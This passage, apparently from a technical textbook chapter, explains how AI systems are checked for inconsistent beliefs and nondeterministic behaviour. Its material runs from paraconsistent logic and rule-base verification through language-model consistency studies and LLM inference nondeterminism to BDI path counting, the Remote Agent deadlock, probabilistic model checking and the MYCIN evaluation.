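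No algorithm can decide in every case whether beliefs expressed in the full language of first-order logic are consistent. Schwartz (2013) points out in *Dynamic Reasoning Systems* that an agent would effectively have to be omniscient to guarantee consistency, because it would have to know whether any consequence of its beliefs is a contradiction. People can't guarantee consistency either, and often hold inconsistent beliefs without noticing.

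### Four ways to repair the robot's beliefs

Belief revision gets rid of the contradiction by giving up a belief. In the best-known theory, which Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published in 1985, a belief set is always consistent and contains everything it entails. Such a set is infinite, so no computer can store it. Truth maintenance, which Jon Doyle developed in the 1970s, is a more practical method that keeps track of where each belief came from. In Schwartz's version, every belief carries a time stamp, a list of what it was derived from and a list of what has been derived from it. The robot's record might look like this:

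| Time | Belief | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | open | camera |
| 2 | locked → ¬open | programmer |
| 3 | wet | floor sensor |
| 4 | locked | door system |
| 5 | ¬open | 2 and 4 |
| 6 | open ∧ ¬open | 1 and 5 |

Entry 6 is a contradiction, so the program traces it back to entries 1 and 5, and traces 5 back to 2 and 4. The camera's report, the programmer's rule or the door system's report could therefore be wrong. The contradiction doesn't depend on "wet", so the robot keeps that belief. If the designer has ranked the door system above the camera, the program marks entry 1 as disbelieved, along with entry 6, which depended on it. The robot now believes that the door is closed and looks for another route.

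The robot gave up the camera's belief because of the designer's ranking, not because logic required that choice. If the camera was right, the robot has given up a true belief and kept a false one. The method also finds only the contradictions that the program has derived. If the robot had never applied its rule, "open" and "locked" would both have stayed on the list.

The philosopher Nuel Belnap proposed in the 1970s that a computer could keep both reports when they contradict each other. His logic has four values: true, false, neither and both. *Neuro-Symbolic Strong-AI Robots with Closed Knowledge Assumption* (Majkić, 2026) uses this logic for robots, and every basic fact starts as "neither" until the robot learns something about it. The values can be ordered by information or by truth. In the information ordering, "neither" is at the bottom, "both" is at the top, and "true" and "false"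 are in between. In the truth ordering, "false" is at the bottom, "true" is at the top, and the other two are in between, unranked relative to each other.

The camera's report and the door system's report combine to give "open" the value "both", while "wet" is simply "true". Negation swaps "true" and "false" and leaves the other two values unchanged, so ¬open is also "both". An "or" statement takes the lowest value that is at least as high as each part in the order of truth. Suppose that Q, "the corridor is empty", is false. Then open ∨ Q has the value "both". If the robot accepts any statement whose value is "true" or "both", it accepts the first three lines of the explosion argument but not Q, so line 4 no longer follows. A logic in which a contradiction does not imply everything is called paraconsistent.

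Belnap's logic gives up the inference in line 4, which people use all the time. If the medicine is in drawer 1 or drawer 2, and it isn't in drawer 1, a person concludes that it is in drawer 2. This doesn't follow in Belnap's logic, because "it is in drawer 1" might have the value "both". The designer also has to define "if" separately, because reading "if P then Q" as "not-P or Q" would make modus ponens invalid for the same reason. The robot also still has to decide whether to drive at a door it believes is both open and not open.

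Argumentation, which Kakas and Michael favour for building assistants, compares the reasons for each side. The robot has one argument that the door is open, because the camera reports it, and another that it is closed, because the door system reports it locked and locked doors are not open. Each argument attacks the other. A cautious agent accepts neither conclusion, while a bolder one may accept either. If the robot then learns that its camera often mistakes closed glass doors for open ones, it has a third argument, which attacks the camera argument. Nothing attacks this third argument, so it defeats the camera argument and the robot can accept that the door is closed. Explosion does not arise as long as the system excludes arguments whose own premises contradict each other. The drawback is that one more argument, such as a report that someone has just cleaned and recalibrated the camera,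 can reverse the conclusion. Working out which arguments survive can also take exponential time.

Splitting beliefs into compartments lets the robot keep classical logic, but only within each compartment. One compartment holds what the sensors report, "open" and "wet". Another holds the building's information, "locked" and the rule, from which the robot derives ¬open. Each compartment is consistent, so neither explodes. People seem to do something similar. The philosopher David Lewis recalled once believing that a street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the railway nearby ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel, though he never used all three beliefs at once. But the robot misses conclusions that need beliefs from both compartments. If a rule requires it to warn the cleaners whenever a floor is wet beside a locked door, it will never do so, because "wet" and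 "locked" are in different compartments.

### Searching rule bases for contradictions

In the 1980s, engineers began to look for contradictions in expert systems before putting them into use. An expert system is a program that stores a specialist's knowledge as if–then rules. *Principles and practice in verifying rule-based systems* (Preece, Shinghal and Batarekh, 1992) uses first-order logic to define the faults and compares five tools that search for them. Below, K is the set of rules, and ⊢ means that the right-hand side can be derived from the left.

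*Inconsistency*, also called ambivalence, occurs when a system can derive, from its knowledge base K and some permitted set of inputs E, a combination of conclusions that a domain expert has declared impossible. A statement together with its negation always counts as impossible.

A rule r is *redundant* if it can be derived from the rest of K (K \ {r} ⊢ r). For example, the rule that professors are graduates is redundant if K also contains the rules that professors have PhDs, people with PhDs have bachelor's degrees, and people with bachelor's degrees are graduates.

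One rule *subsumes* another if it reaches the same conclusion from more general conditions. For example, "every professor is on the faculty" subsumes "if Marvin is a tenured professor, Marvin is on the faculty".

A chain of rules is *circular* when each rule's conclusion supplies a condition of the next, and the last rule's conclusion supplies a condition of the first. The program could then loop forever.

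Here is a pair of their rules that produces an inconsistency:

- EnrolledIn(c, y) ∧ GradCourse(c) → GradStudent(y)
- EnrolledIn(c, y) ∧ UndergradCourse(c) → Undergrad(y)

The two rules conflict, though each looks sensible. If Marvin takes one graduate course and one undergraduate course, they make him both a graduate student and an undergraduate, which the expert has declared impossible. The checker can find this conflict without running the system on any student. A person must then decide what is wrong, because the faults it finds are only symptoms of possible errors. A redundant rule, for example, may be harmless, or its author may have left out a condition.

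The early tools compared rules two at a time. The Rule Checker Program, which Stanford researchers wrote in 1982, and Lockheed's CHECK of 1985 both needed about *n*²/2 comparisons for *n* rules, which takes little computation. CHECK reported a conflict only if the two rules had identical conditions, so it missed the one between P ∧ Q → R and Q → ¬R. Neither tool could detect an inconsistency that arose through a chain of rules. This matters for the robot, whose beliefs "open" and "locked" do not conflict until the rule connects them.

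KB-Reducer, from AT&T Bell Laboratories, handled chains by working out the smallest sets of inputs that lead to each conclusion. The rule base is inconsistent if two conflicting conclusions have compatible inputs. In the worst case, the tool must generate 3ⁿ sets for *n* inputs, because each input can be true, false or absent. On a real rule base with 570 rules, it generated 35,000 sets in ten hours on a workstation of the time. COVER, a tool by Preece and colleagues that also looks for missing rules, generated about 11,000 combinations on a rule base with 49 parameters of three values each. Checking every combination would have required 3⁴⁹, or about 2.4 × 10²³.

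That is decent evidence for the reply to Cherniak, since real rule bases were far from the worst case. But COVER needed less computation partly because it assumed that it had to combine only parameters that existing rules already connected. If the engineers had overlooked a connection altogether, COVER could miss it too.

These checks also missed every rule that was wrong but contradicted nothing. Meseguer and Preece, in *Assessing the Role of Formal Specifications in Verification and Validation*, compare a consistency check to making sure no number in a calculation is too large for the computer to store. This is useful, but the answer can still be wrong. The tools also assumed monotonic reasoning and rules without degrees of confidence, which excluded many of the systems people wanted to check.

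### Language models that contradict themselves

A language model has no list of rules to search, so researchers ask it questions and compare the answers. They don't need to know the right answers, only how the answers should be related. *Position* (2026) argues that developers should train models directly to respect these relations. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes one failure, in which a model answered "no" when asked whether the Ajay River is south of the Salar de Arizaro, and "no" again to the logically opposite question, with plausible reasoning both times.

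*Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, 2026) tests how often rewording a question changes a model's answer. It uses 350 questions with four variants of each. Some variants used a double negative or the passive voice, and others replaced "if P then Q" with "if not Q then not P". OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly, but got all five versions right for only 86.6%. Five independent answers at 98.9% accuracy would all be right about 95% of the time, so the rewording caused some of the drop. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini dropped from 98.9% to 60.3%. The passive voice made hardly any difference to either model. Over half of GPT-5.4's failures were in a group of questions with stacked negatives, such as asking whether it is not the case that it is not true that cats are mammals.

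Not all of these failures are contradictions. When Gu and Chen had GPT-5.4 reason at length, it handled stacked negatives much better, but its overall score stayed at 86.6%. It began answering "cannot be determined" to valid inferences with "all" and "some", which accounted for 40 of its 47 failures. A model that answers "yes" to one version and "cannot be determined" to another has made a mistake, but it has not asserted both P and not-P.

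Linked questions are harder for models. Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026), in *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, gave models a set of facts, such as a schedule with limits on room capacity, and then asked several questions about it. A model might say that two meetings can overlap and that the room's capacity is never exceeded, when the facts don't allow both. A solver checked whether all the answers could be true together with the facts. Five open-weight models got 74% to 80% of individual answers right, but only 46% to 56% of their sets of answers passed. The failure rate overstates how often the models contradict themselves, because a single answer that conflicts with the facts also fails a set.

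Salla and colleagues then applied something close to truth maintenance. After each answer, the solver checked the accumulated commitments and, if they clashed, identified a group of statements that could not all be true. The model then revised its answer or withdrew an earlier one. The share of consistent sets rose to between 88% and 94%, but the method took roughly one and a half times as much computing time. *BeliefBank* (2021) had already used a solver to revise a language model's clashing beliefs, which also improved the model's accuracy. The weak point of such methods is the translation from text into logic, which was correct in about 93% of the cases Salla and colleagues checked by hand.

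Models also give inconsistent probabilities. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) compared the ratings that models gave to the "true" and "false" versions of a claim. The two ratings should add up to one. When the models were shown evidence, the ratings added up to exactly one in 215 of 288 pairs for a Qwen model and 210 of 288 for a Llama model.

More capable models seem to have more consistent beliefs. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable models came closer to following Bayes' theorem, the rule for how evidence should change a probability. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, argue that other tests exaggerate inconsistency, because a model may vary its answer when a question is ambiguous or when it has no preference. They wrote 175 questions meant to exclude both cases,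 such as whether it is fine to drive after four beers, and asked each 20 times. Another model sorted the answers into incompatible positions. Sixteen OpenAI and Anthropic models, including Claude Fable 5, averaged the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question.

The exceptions were versions of GPT-4.1 that researchers had trained further on narrow material. One of them, trained to write insecure code, averaged about 2.4 positions and gave five incompatible accounts of who it was. Graham and colleagues caution that a good score doesn't show that a model is coherent, since they tested only for blatant contradictions. Their result is compatible with the poor scores on linked questions, because a model can give the same answer to one clear question 20 times and still fail to notice what five different answers imply together.

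### What a verifier can still prove

Explosion affects the logic the system reasons in, but the verifier's logic can stay consistent. Let B(p) mean that p is on the robot's list of beliefs. B(open) and B(¬open) are separate facts about the list, so both can be true without contradiction. Each can be true or false, and the four combinations match Belnap's four values: neither, true only, false only, and both. An ordinary model checker can therefore handle a four-valued agent with two yes-or-no variables for each proposition, although *n* propositions then have 4ⁿ combinations instead of 2ⁿ.

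A verifier can require that the robot never acts on a belief that it also denies:

□ (drive → (B(open) ∧ ¬B(¬open)))

Suppose the programmer wrote a plan whose only condition is B(open). The checker finds a counterexample in which the camera reports the door open, the door system reports it locked, the rule adds ¬open, and the robot drives at the door. Adding the condition ¬B(¬open) to the plan removes this run. The robot must also check its list and start driving in a single step. Otherwise ¬open could arrive in between, which is the same timing fault that let the lift move with its door open.

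The property covers only the beliefs on the list, so the robot may still drive if it has not yet applied its rule to "locked". One solution is to require the robot, before it acts, to apply its rules until they add nothing new, and to prove that this process always ends. It always ends for a finite set of simple rules that only add beliefs.

Qu and Veres have a stricter rule for safety-critical situations. While some perceptions are undecided, the robot may take only actions that obey its rules under every combination of their truth values. For example, if the robot is unsure whether the door is open and whether someone is standing behind it, it may drive only if driving is safe in all four cases. The number of combinations doubles with each undecided perception, so Qu and Veres represent sets of combinations in compressed form to make the check fast enough to run on the robot.

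Just as the lift had to open its door eventually, the robot must not stay stuck:

□ ((B(open) ∧ B(¬open)) → ◇ ¬(B(open) ∧ B(¬open)))

This means that every contradiction about the door eventually goes away. It holds if the robot uses truth maintenance and always disbelieves one of the suspects, but if the robot only waits for its sensors to agree, the proof must assume that they eventually will. A verifier can also prove that a contradiction doesn't spread to unrelated beliefs. If no chain of rules leads from "open" or "locked" to "wet", a contradiction about the door can never change what the robot believes about the floor.

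All these proofs need a list of beliefs and a program that consults it. In a language-model agent, the program around the model can keep such a list, as the solver in Salla and colleagues' experiment did, and block any action that depends on a disputed entry. The proof then covers the list and the blocking, but it does not show that the entries will match the model's answers when someone rewords the question.

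## Nondeterminism and the number of possible behaviours

A language model can also give different answers to the same question, worded the same way. This is one form of nondeterminism, which means that more than one next step is possible from the same described state. How much nondeterminism a system has depends partly on how its state is described. For example, a coin toss is unpredictable to someone who knows only that the coin is in the air, and less so to someone who knows its exact speed and spin.

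### Where it comes from

The hospital robot could have all of the following sources of nondeterminism:

- *The environment.* The fire door may be open or closed when the robot arrives, and someone may step out in front of it.
- *Choice between plans.* The robot has two plans for reaching the ward, and the program does not specify which one it tries first.
- *Concurrency.* One process reads the camera while another steers, and the operating system decides which of them runs next.
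- *Random sampling.* Some planning programs choose at random to get out of dead ends, and language models usually choose their words at random.
- *Numerical effects.* Rounding errors can change a language model's output even when its settings rule out random choices.

Menzies and Pecheur call the environment's nondeterminism external and the system's own nondeterminism internal. A tester can control the environment, for example by closing the door and running the test again. Internal choices are harder to control, so the same test may pass on one run and fail on the next, and it is hard to tell how many of the possible choices the tests have covered. Designers accept this because internal nondeterminism can be useful. For example, random choices have let planning programs generate plans ten to a hundred times bigger than any that exhaustive search had produced.

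### The same prompt, different answers

A language model gives a score to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next, and the software picks one at random, favouring high scores. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. According to *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026), most providers set it to 1.0 by default. At temperature zero the software always picks the token with the highest score, so the same prompt should produce the same answer.

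In practice, a language model often gives different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The first 102 tokens were always the same, but then 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

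The variation starts with rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. On an ordinary computer, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes to 0, because adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ doesn't change the stored number, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes to 0.1. A server processes several users' requests in a batch, and its software splits up the sums differently for different batch sizes. One user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server.

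*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes the changes of order to parallel threads, which do not always run in the same sequence. Thinking Machines Lab considers this explanation incomplete, because repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same graphics processor gave exactly the same result each time. The server's output is fixed once all the requests in the batch are fixed, but a user doesn't know what the other requests are, so to that user the server is nondeterministic. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that fixing the seed of the random-number generator makes the sampling repeatable, but repeatable arithmetic requires different software.

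Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. With a common 16-bit number format, the wording of one small reasoning model's answers differed across these set-ups for over 90% of the problems in a mathematics test. With 32-bit numbers, it differed for only 2.2%. The model's score on this test varied much less than its wording, with a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point. On a harder test the standard deviation was 9 points, but that test has only 30 problems, so each is worth more than 3 points.

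The differences begin where the model's two highest-scoring tokens are almost tied. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) compared 32,640 token choices by a very small model when it ran alone and when it ran in batches of 32. The top token changed in 62 cases (0.19%), all of them near-ties. With 32-bit numbers, no token changed. Even a low rate per token matters, because one changed token can change the rest of the answer. At 0.19% per token, a 400-token answer has about a 53% chance of at least one change, if the changes are independent.

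The effect also depended on the length of the text. At 384 tokens, batches of 8 or 16 altered the gap between the two best scores more than half the time. At 512 tokens, no batch size altered it, so a tester who tried only that length would have concluded that the model was deterministic. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty also trained models to widen the gap. On school mathematics problems, this cut the share of differing answers from 53.8% to 38.1%, but it also lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points.

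Software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size removes this variation. With it, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical, but it is slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 in a separate speed test. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34%, and *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) notes that serving software has begun to adopt the method. People who rent a model usually can't choose how the arithmetic is done, but the variation can have little effect on average scores. In *MemCode* (2026), the scores from six runs of a 1,540-question test at temperature zero differed by at most 0.84 percentage points.

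Repeatable output makes faults easier to reproduce, but it does not guarantee correct answers, and a proof does not require it. Whenever the two highest-scoring tokens are nearly tied, the verifier can treat either as possible and try to prove that the system is safe in both cases.

### Proofs about every path

Formal methods handle nondeterminism by covering every possible run. Proving M ⊨ φ shows that the property φ holds in every run the model M permits, so nobody has to predict which run will happen. Researchers invented model checking in the 1980s for communication protocols, in which several machines act at once and messages can arrive in many orders. Designers can also leave choices open on purpose. If a model lets a robot try its plans in any order and the proof succeeds, the property holds whatever order the programmer later picks.

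A model that leaves the order of two processes completely open also allows a run in which one of them never gets a turn. In that run, the robot never delivers the medicine, so a check that it eventually does will fail. Verifiers usually rule out such runs with a fairness assumption, for example that every process that is ready to run eventually gets a turn.

The difficulty is the number of possible runs. Two processes of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and three such processes in about 5.6 trillion. Many of these orders are equivalent. If the camera process changes one variable and the steering process changes another, both orders lead to the same state, so a model checker can explore just one. Menzies and Pecheur call this the diamond principle, because the two routes separate and then meet again. This shortcut doesn't help when the processes share data, which is also when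 timing faults arise.

### Counting an agent's paths

In *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems*, Winikoff and Cranefield (2014) counted the paths through BDI agents, leaving out concurrency to find out how many paths come from flexibility alone. In one example, a goal has two plans, one consisting of actions a, b and c, and the other of actions d and e. The agent can start with either plan, and each action can succeed or fail.

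Suppose that a failed plan ends the attempt. The plan a, b, c can succeed in one way and fail in three, one for each action. The plan d, e can succeed in one way and fail in two, so there are 7 paths in total.

Most BDI agents try another plan when one fails. The paths are then:

- The agent's first choice of plan succeeds: 2 paths.
- a, b, c fails and then d, e succeeds: 3 paths.
- d, e fails and then a, b, c succeeds: 2 paths.
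- Both plans fail: 3 × 2 = 6 combinations, in either order, which makes 12 paths.

The total is 19. Larger agents have plans that contain subgoals, each with plans of its own. To count their paths, Winikoff and Cranefield assumed a regular tree in which every goal has *j* plans and every plan above the bottom level has *k* subgoals. Each of these plans also has ℓ actions before the first subgoal, ℓ between each subgoal and the next, and ℓ after the last. A plan at the bottom has only ℓ actions, so it can succeed in 1 way and fail in ℓ ways.

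If each subgoal can succeed in *s* ways and fail in *f* ways, a plan with *k* subgoals has:

- successes: sᵏ
- failures: ℓ + (f + ℓs)(1 + s + s² + … + sᵏ⁻¹)

The first ℓ counts failures among the actions before the first subgoal. Each subgoal may then fail in *f* ways, or succeed in *s* ways, after which one of the next ℓ actions may fail. The last bracket counts the ways of reaching each subgoal.

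If each plan can succeed in S ways and fail in F ways, a goal with *j* plans has:

- without retrying: jS successes and jF failures
- with retrying: jS + j(j − 1)FS + … + j!Fʲ⁻¹S successes, and j!Fʲ failures

An agent that retries can succeed with its first plan, with its second after the first fails, and so on. The goal fails only if every plan fails, and the agent can try j plans in j! different orders.

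With two plans per goal, two subgoals per plan and ℓ = 1, a goal at the lowest level can succeed in 4 ways and fail in 2 if the agent tries the other plan when one fails. A plan one level up can succeed in 4² = 16 ways and fail in 1 + (2 + 4)(1 + 4) = 31, so its goal can succeed in 2 × 16 + 2 × 31 × 16 = 1,024 ways and fail in 2 × 31² = 1,922. Adding one more level gives 6,332,669,231,104 ways to succeed and about 18 trillion ways to fail. Testing them all at a thousand tests a second would take almost 780 years.

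The table gives successes and failures together for four trees, all with ℓ = 1. The last column gives the largest number of paths that an ordinary loop-free program of the same size can have.

| Plans per goal | Subgoals per plan | Levels of goals | Actions | Paths without retrying | Paths with retrying | Ordinary program, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 62 | 742 | 2.5 × 10¹³ | 7.0 × 10⁹ |
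| 3 | 3 | 3 | 363 | 7.9 million | 3.6 × 10¹⁰⁷ | 5.4 × 10⁵⁷ |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 776 | 7.6 × 10¹² | 9.1 × 10¹⁵⁷ | 2.5 × 10¹²³ |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 627 | 5.2 × 10¹⁰ | 1.1 × 10¹⁸⁵ | 5.2 × 10⁹⁹ |

Retrying accounts for most of the growth, which surprised Winikoff and Cranefield. The comparison also understates the difference from ordinary programs, because it uses their maximum number of paths and few programs come near it. A program with nine statements can have up to 27 paths, but the average over all such programs is about 6. However, an ordinary program could also retry if its programmer wrote the extra code, and it would then have just as many behaviours, spread over more statements. The large counts therefore come from the flexibility, and BDI languages let programmers write a lot of flexibility in little code.

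Real agents are less regular than these trees, so Winikoff and Cranefield analysed an agent that managed business processes at the carmaker Daimler. It had 57 goals and between 1.6 × 10¹² and 1.3 × 10²¹ paths, depending on how many actions each plan contained. They also checked whether most paths involve unrealistically many failures. In the tree with 363 actions, about 10⁴⁸ paths remain even when failures are limited to a tenth of the actions performed.

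Covering all paths is a very strict testing standard. A weaker one, "all edges", requires only that the tests take every branch of the program at least once. In *BDI Agent Testability Revisited*, Winikoff (2017) found that the smallest tree in the table needs 141 tests by this standard, and the tree with 627 actions needs 10,777. Ordinary programs of the same sizes need at most 62 and 627 tests, or 122 and 4,362 if they contain a realistic number of exception handlers (code that deals with errors). BDI programs were harder to test in three of the four cases, but the tree with 776 actions needed only 1,585 tests, compared with up to 6,940 for an ordinary program with exception handlers.

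Running this many tests is feasible, but Winikoff considers "all edges" a minimum. An agent's history matters because a plan that works on a fresh start may fail after another plan has moved the robot halfway down a corridor. The 141 tests might not include that combination.

### Many paths, fewer states

A model checker explores states rather than paths, and many paths can share a state, as the lift's paths did. Suppose the agent with 62 actions needs to remember only which action comes next and, for each goal it is still pursuing, whether the other plan has failed. Six of its actions belong to plans for the top goal, 24 are one level down, and 32 are at the bottom. At these levels the agent is pursuing one, two or three goals respectively, so there are 2, 4 or 8 possible records of which plans have failed. That makes 6 × 2 + 24 × 4 + 32 × 8 = 364 states. Adding one state for success and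 one for failure gives 366 states, which cover all 25 trillion paths.

This is the best case, because failed plans that leave traces in the agent's beliefs or in the world add states, and at worst almost every path leads to a different state. The difficulty of model checking therefore depends more on how much of its history an agent carries forward than on how many paths it has. Winikoff and Cranefield considered model checking promising for this reason, though in 2014 it could handle only quite small agent programs.

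### Why testing missed the Remote Agent's deadlock

Even a thorough test programme can miss concurrency errors. NASA's Remote Agent froze in flight after a year of testing, a failure that Havelund, Lowry and colleagues describe in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*. The software took control of the Deep Space One probe on the morning of 17 May 1999. By seven the next morning it had achieved 70% of its objectives, but controllers then noticed that it had not carried out a command. Two threads were each waiting for an event that only the other could provide.

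The similar fault that model checking had found in 1997 involved a monitoring process, which checked for problems and then slept until a signal woke it. The fault took four steps:

1. The monitor checks the spacecraft's records and finds no problem.
2. It checks whether any new signals have arrived. None have, so it decides to sleep.
3. Before it goes to sleep, a problem occurs and another process sends the signal.
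4. The monitor goes to sleep and waits for a signal that has already come.

The fault can be fixed by making steps 2 and 4 a critical section, a stretch of code that other processes can't interrupt. Without one, the fault appears only if the signal arrives in the very short time between the two steps.

Testing uncovered 100 to 200 bugs in 18 months, but most tests ran on simplified simulators because the realistic ones were slow and other teams needed them. Of about 611 tests that Menzies and Pecheur list, some 570 ran at 7 or 35 times real speed with no flight hardware, and only one ran on the actual spacecraft. A simplified simulator may never produce the timings of the real system.

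More than 300 hours of testing on the realistic system also failed to reveal the deadlock. If a fault occurs at random, on average once every 100 hours, there is about a 5% chance that it won't appear in 300 hours of testing. So 300 hours without a failure are decent evidence that a fault occurs less often than once every 100 hours. But a fault that occurs at that rate still has an 18% chance of appearing in a 20-hour flight. Even this weak assurance requires test conditions that match the flight, and nobody had anticipated the conditions in which the Remote Agent froze.

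A model checker controls the order of events and tries every order that matters, so finding an error does not depend on unlucky timing. The 1997 team reduced about 3,000 lines of code to a 500-line model, and each check explored between 3,000 and 200,000 states in at most 20 seconds. After the flight, the same NASA group looked for the deadlock without talking to the engineers who had debugged it. They read the code to identify a suspicious part, modelled it, and found the error with a model checker. They already knew that a deadlock existed, so the 1997 result is better evidence that the method can find errors in advance.

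Mission managers decided not to send the probe a corrected version because it had not been tested enough and they thought the deadlock was very unlikely to recur.

### Testing agents in simulated time

A simulator can give testers some of a model checker's control over timing. In a discrete event simulation, simulated time jumps from one event to the next, and the simulator controls the order of events. It can replay a run exactly, so testers can reproduce a fault while they investigate it.

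To test BDI agents in simulation, developers usually have to write a second version of the agent, which may not behave like the one they deploy. *Testing BDI-based Multi-Agent Systems using Discrete Event Simulation* (Baiardi, Burattini and colleagues, 2026) connects the BDI language JaKtA to the simulator Alchemist so that the same agent program can run in simulation and in the real world, though developers still have to model the environment.

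Simulator designers also have to decide what counts as one event. A BDI agent repeatedly senses its surroundings, deliberates and acts. If the simulator treats each such cycle as a single event, nothing can happen between an agent's sensing and its acting. Two simulated drones could then never both see the same free space and fly into it, though real drones could. Dividing the cycle into smaller events makes such a collision possible in the simulation, but gives the simulator more events to process. Baiardi and colleagues tried different divisions in a simulated drone scenario and warn that a poor choice can give misleading results. Even a faithful simulator covers only the runs that someone tries, so it makes testing more realistic and repeatable but cannot prove that the system is correct.

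### Failure with probability at most p

No one can prove that a hospital robot will always deliver the medicine, because every route might be blocked. A more useful requirement is that failure has probability at most *p*. Probabilistic model checking tests such properties on a model with a probability for each step. The simplest model of this kind is a Markov chain, in which the probabilities depend only on the current state. Here is one for the robot:

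| Current state | Next state | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Main corridor | Delivered | 0.90 |
| Main corridor | Main corridor (tries again) | 0.06 |
| Main corridor | Detour | 0.04 |
| Detour | Delivered | 0.80 |
| Detour | Failed | 0.20 |

The property to check is that the robot eventually fails with probability at most 1%:

P≤0.01 [◇ failed]

Let *x* be the probability of eventual failure from the main corridor. With probability 0.06 the robot is back where it started and still fails with probability *x*. With probability 0.04 it takes the detour, where it fails with probability 0.20. So:

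x = 0.06x + 0.04 × 0.20

This gives x = 0.008 / 0.94, or about 0.85%, and the property holds. The robot can retry any number of times, so there are infinitely many paths, but one equation covers them all. For larger models, the software solves a system of such equations, with one unknown for each state.

Some choices have no sensible probability, such as which plan the agent tries first when the program leaves that open. The model can include these open choices alongside probabilities, which makes it a Markov decision process. The software computes the highest failure probability that any way of making the choices could produce. If that is at most *p*, the property holds whatever the agent chooses. PRISM is a well-known tool for this analysis. In a 2015 workshop talk, Raimondi presented a translator to PRISM from Brahms, a language for modelling people, robots and their interactions.

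The probabilities come from records of past use, manufacturers' failure rates, experiments or expert guesses. The robot meets its 1% limit only if the detour fails at most 23.5% of the time. Suppose the 20% figure comes from 10 failures in 50 trips. A 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 11% to 33%, so the records don't establish that the robot meets the limit, even though the calculation is correct.

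A model can also be wrong about which events depend on each other. Perhaps the engineers measured how often the detour fails on ordinary days, but a fire drill that closes the main corridor often closes the detour too. If the detour fails half the time when the robot needs it, the overall failure probability is 2.1%, more than twice the limit.

Winikoff and Cranefield also calculated failure probabilities, which depend heavily on such assumptions. In the tree with 363 actions, if each action independently has a 5% chance of failing, the agent fails to reach its goal 72% of the time without retrying and 0.81% of the time with it. Retrying therefore makes the agent much more reliable, though it also adds an enormous number of paths. But if there is also a 5% chance, each time the agent needs a plan, that none suits the situation, the failure rate with retrying rises to 12.8%.

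Testers face the same problem when they choose inputs by how often they expect each one to occur in use. Menzies and Pecheur describe a study that deliberately added errors to these expected frequencies. The errors distorted the reliability estimates after a few tests but made almost no difference after 1,000. But the program tested was not a complex AI system, and such systems may need far more tests.

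A language model computes the probabilities of its random choices, so they are known, but each one depends on the whole text so far. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible texts of ten tokens, far too many to list as separate states. Testers can instead estimate the failure rate by sampling. If 3,000 independent runs produce no failure, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000, as long as the prompts in use resemble the ones they tested.

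## The missing specification: what counts as correct

Counting failures over 3,000 runs only works if someone can tell which runs are failures. This is easy for a lift, because everybody agrees the door must not open while the lift is moving. For a program that diagnoses an illness, there may be nothing to compare the answer with. In a report for NASA, *Quality Measures and Assurance for AI Software*, Rushby (1988) found that AI software generally had no requirements or specification. Its users might therefore not notice a wrong answer until much later, for example when a pathologist performed an autopsy or a mechanic took an engine apart.

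### Why nobody writes one

According to Meseguer and Preece's *Verification and validation of knowledge-based systems with formal specifications* (1995), even checks that seem to need no specification rely on an unstated one. For example, the developers of tools that searched rule bases for contradictions assumed that a good rule base has none.

Meseguer and Preece think that expert systems lacked specifications mainly because the people involved did not share an understanding of the task. Users, experts and programmers described it differently, and a task like diagnosis is hard to define precisely. Developers therefore built a prototype and kept changing it until it seemed to do what people wanted. Rushby also cites psychological evidence that people often can't report accurately how they reach their decisions. A doctor may be very good at diagnosis but unable to write down what makes a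 diagnosis correct. Early evaluations used the natural substitute, which was to count whatever a good doctor would say as correct.

### Comparing MYCIN with doctors

MYCIN was an expert system, developed at Stanford in the 1970s, that recommended antibiotics for serious infections. In *The Problem of Evaluation*, Buchanan and Shortliffe (1984) explain that its developers counted its advice as correct if experts agreed with it, even if MYCIN and the experts both turned out to be wrong. The developers did not judge it by whether patients recovered, because patients can die despite the best treatment or recover despite the wrong one.

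In the first two studies, specialists reviewed 15 cases and approved of about 75% of MYCIN's advice. They knew they were judging a computer, and some of their comments reflected their views about computers in medicine. One objected that you would have to see such a patient to judge how sick he was. The developers had hoped for 90%, but they didn't know how human doctors would score on the same test.

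*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared the treatments that MYCIN, seven Stanford doctors and a medical student each prescribed for ten difficult cases of meningitis. Eight specialists from other institutions rated these prescriptions and the treatment each patient had actually received, without knowing who had prescribed what or that one of the prescribers was a program. The study also recorded how often each prescriber left a treatable microbe untreated.

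| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" | Cases with a treatable microbe missed |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 0 |
| Highest-rated faculty specialist | 62.5% | 1 |
| Doctors who treated the patients | 57.5% | 0 |
| Lowest-rated faculty specialist | 42.5% | 0 |
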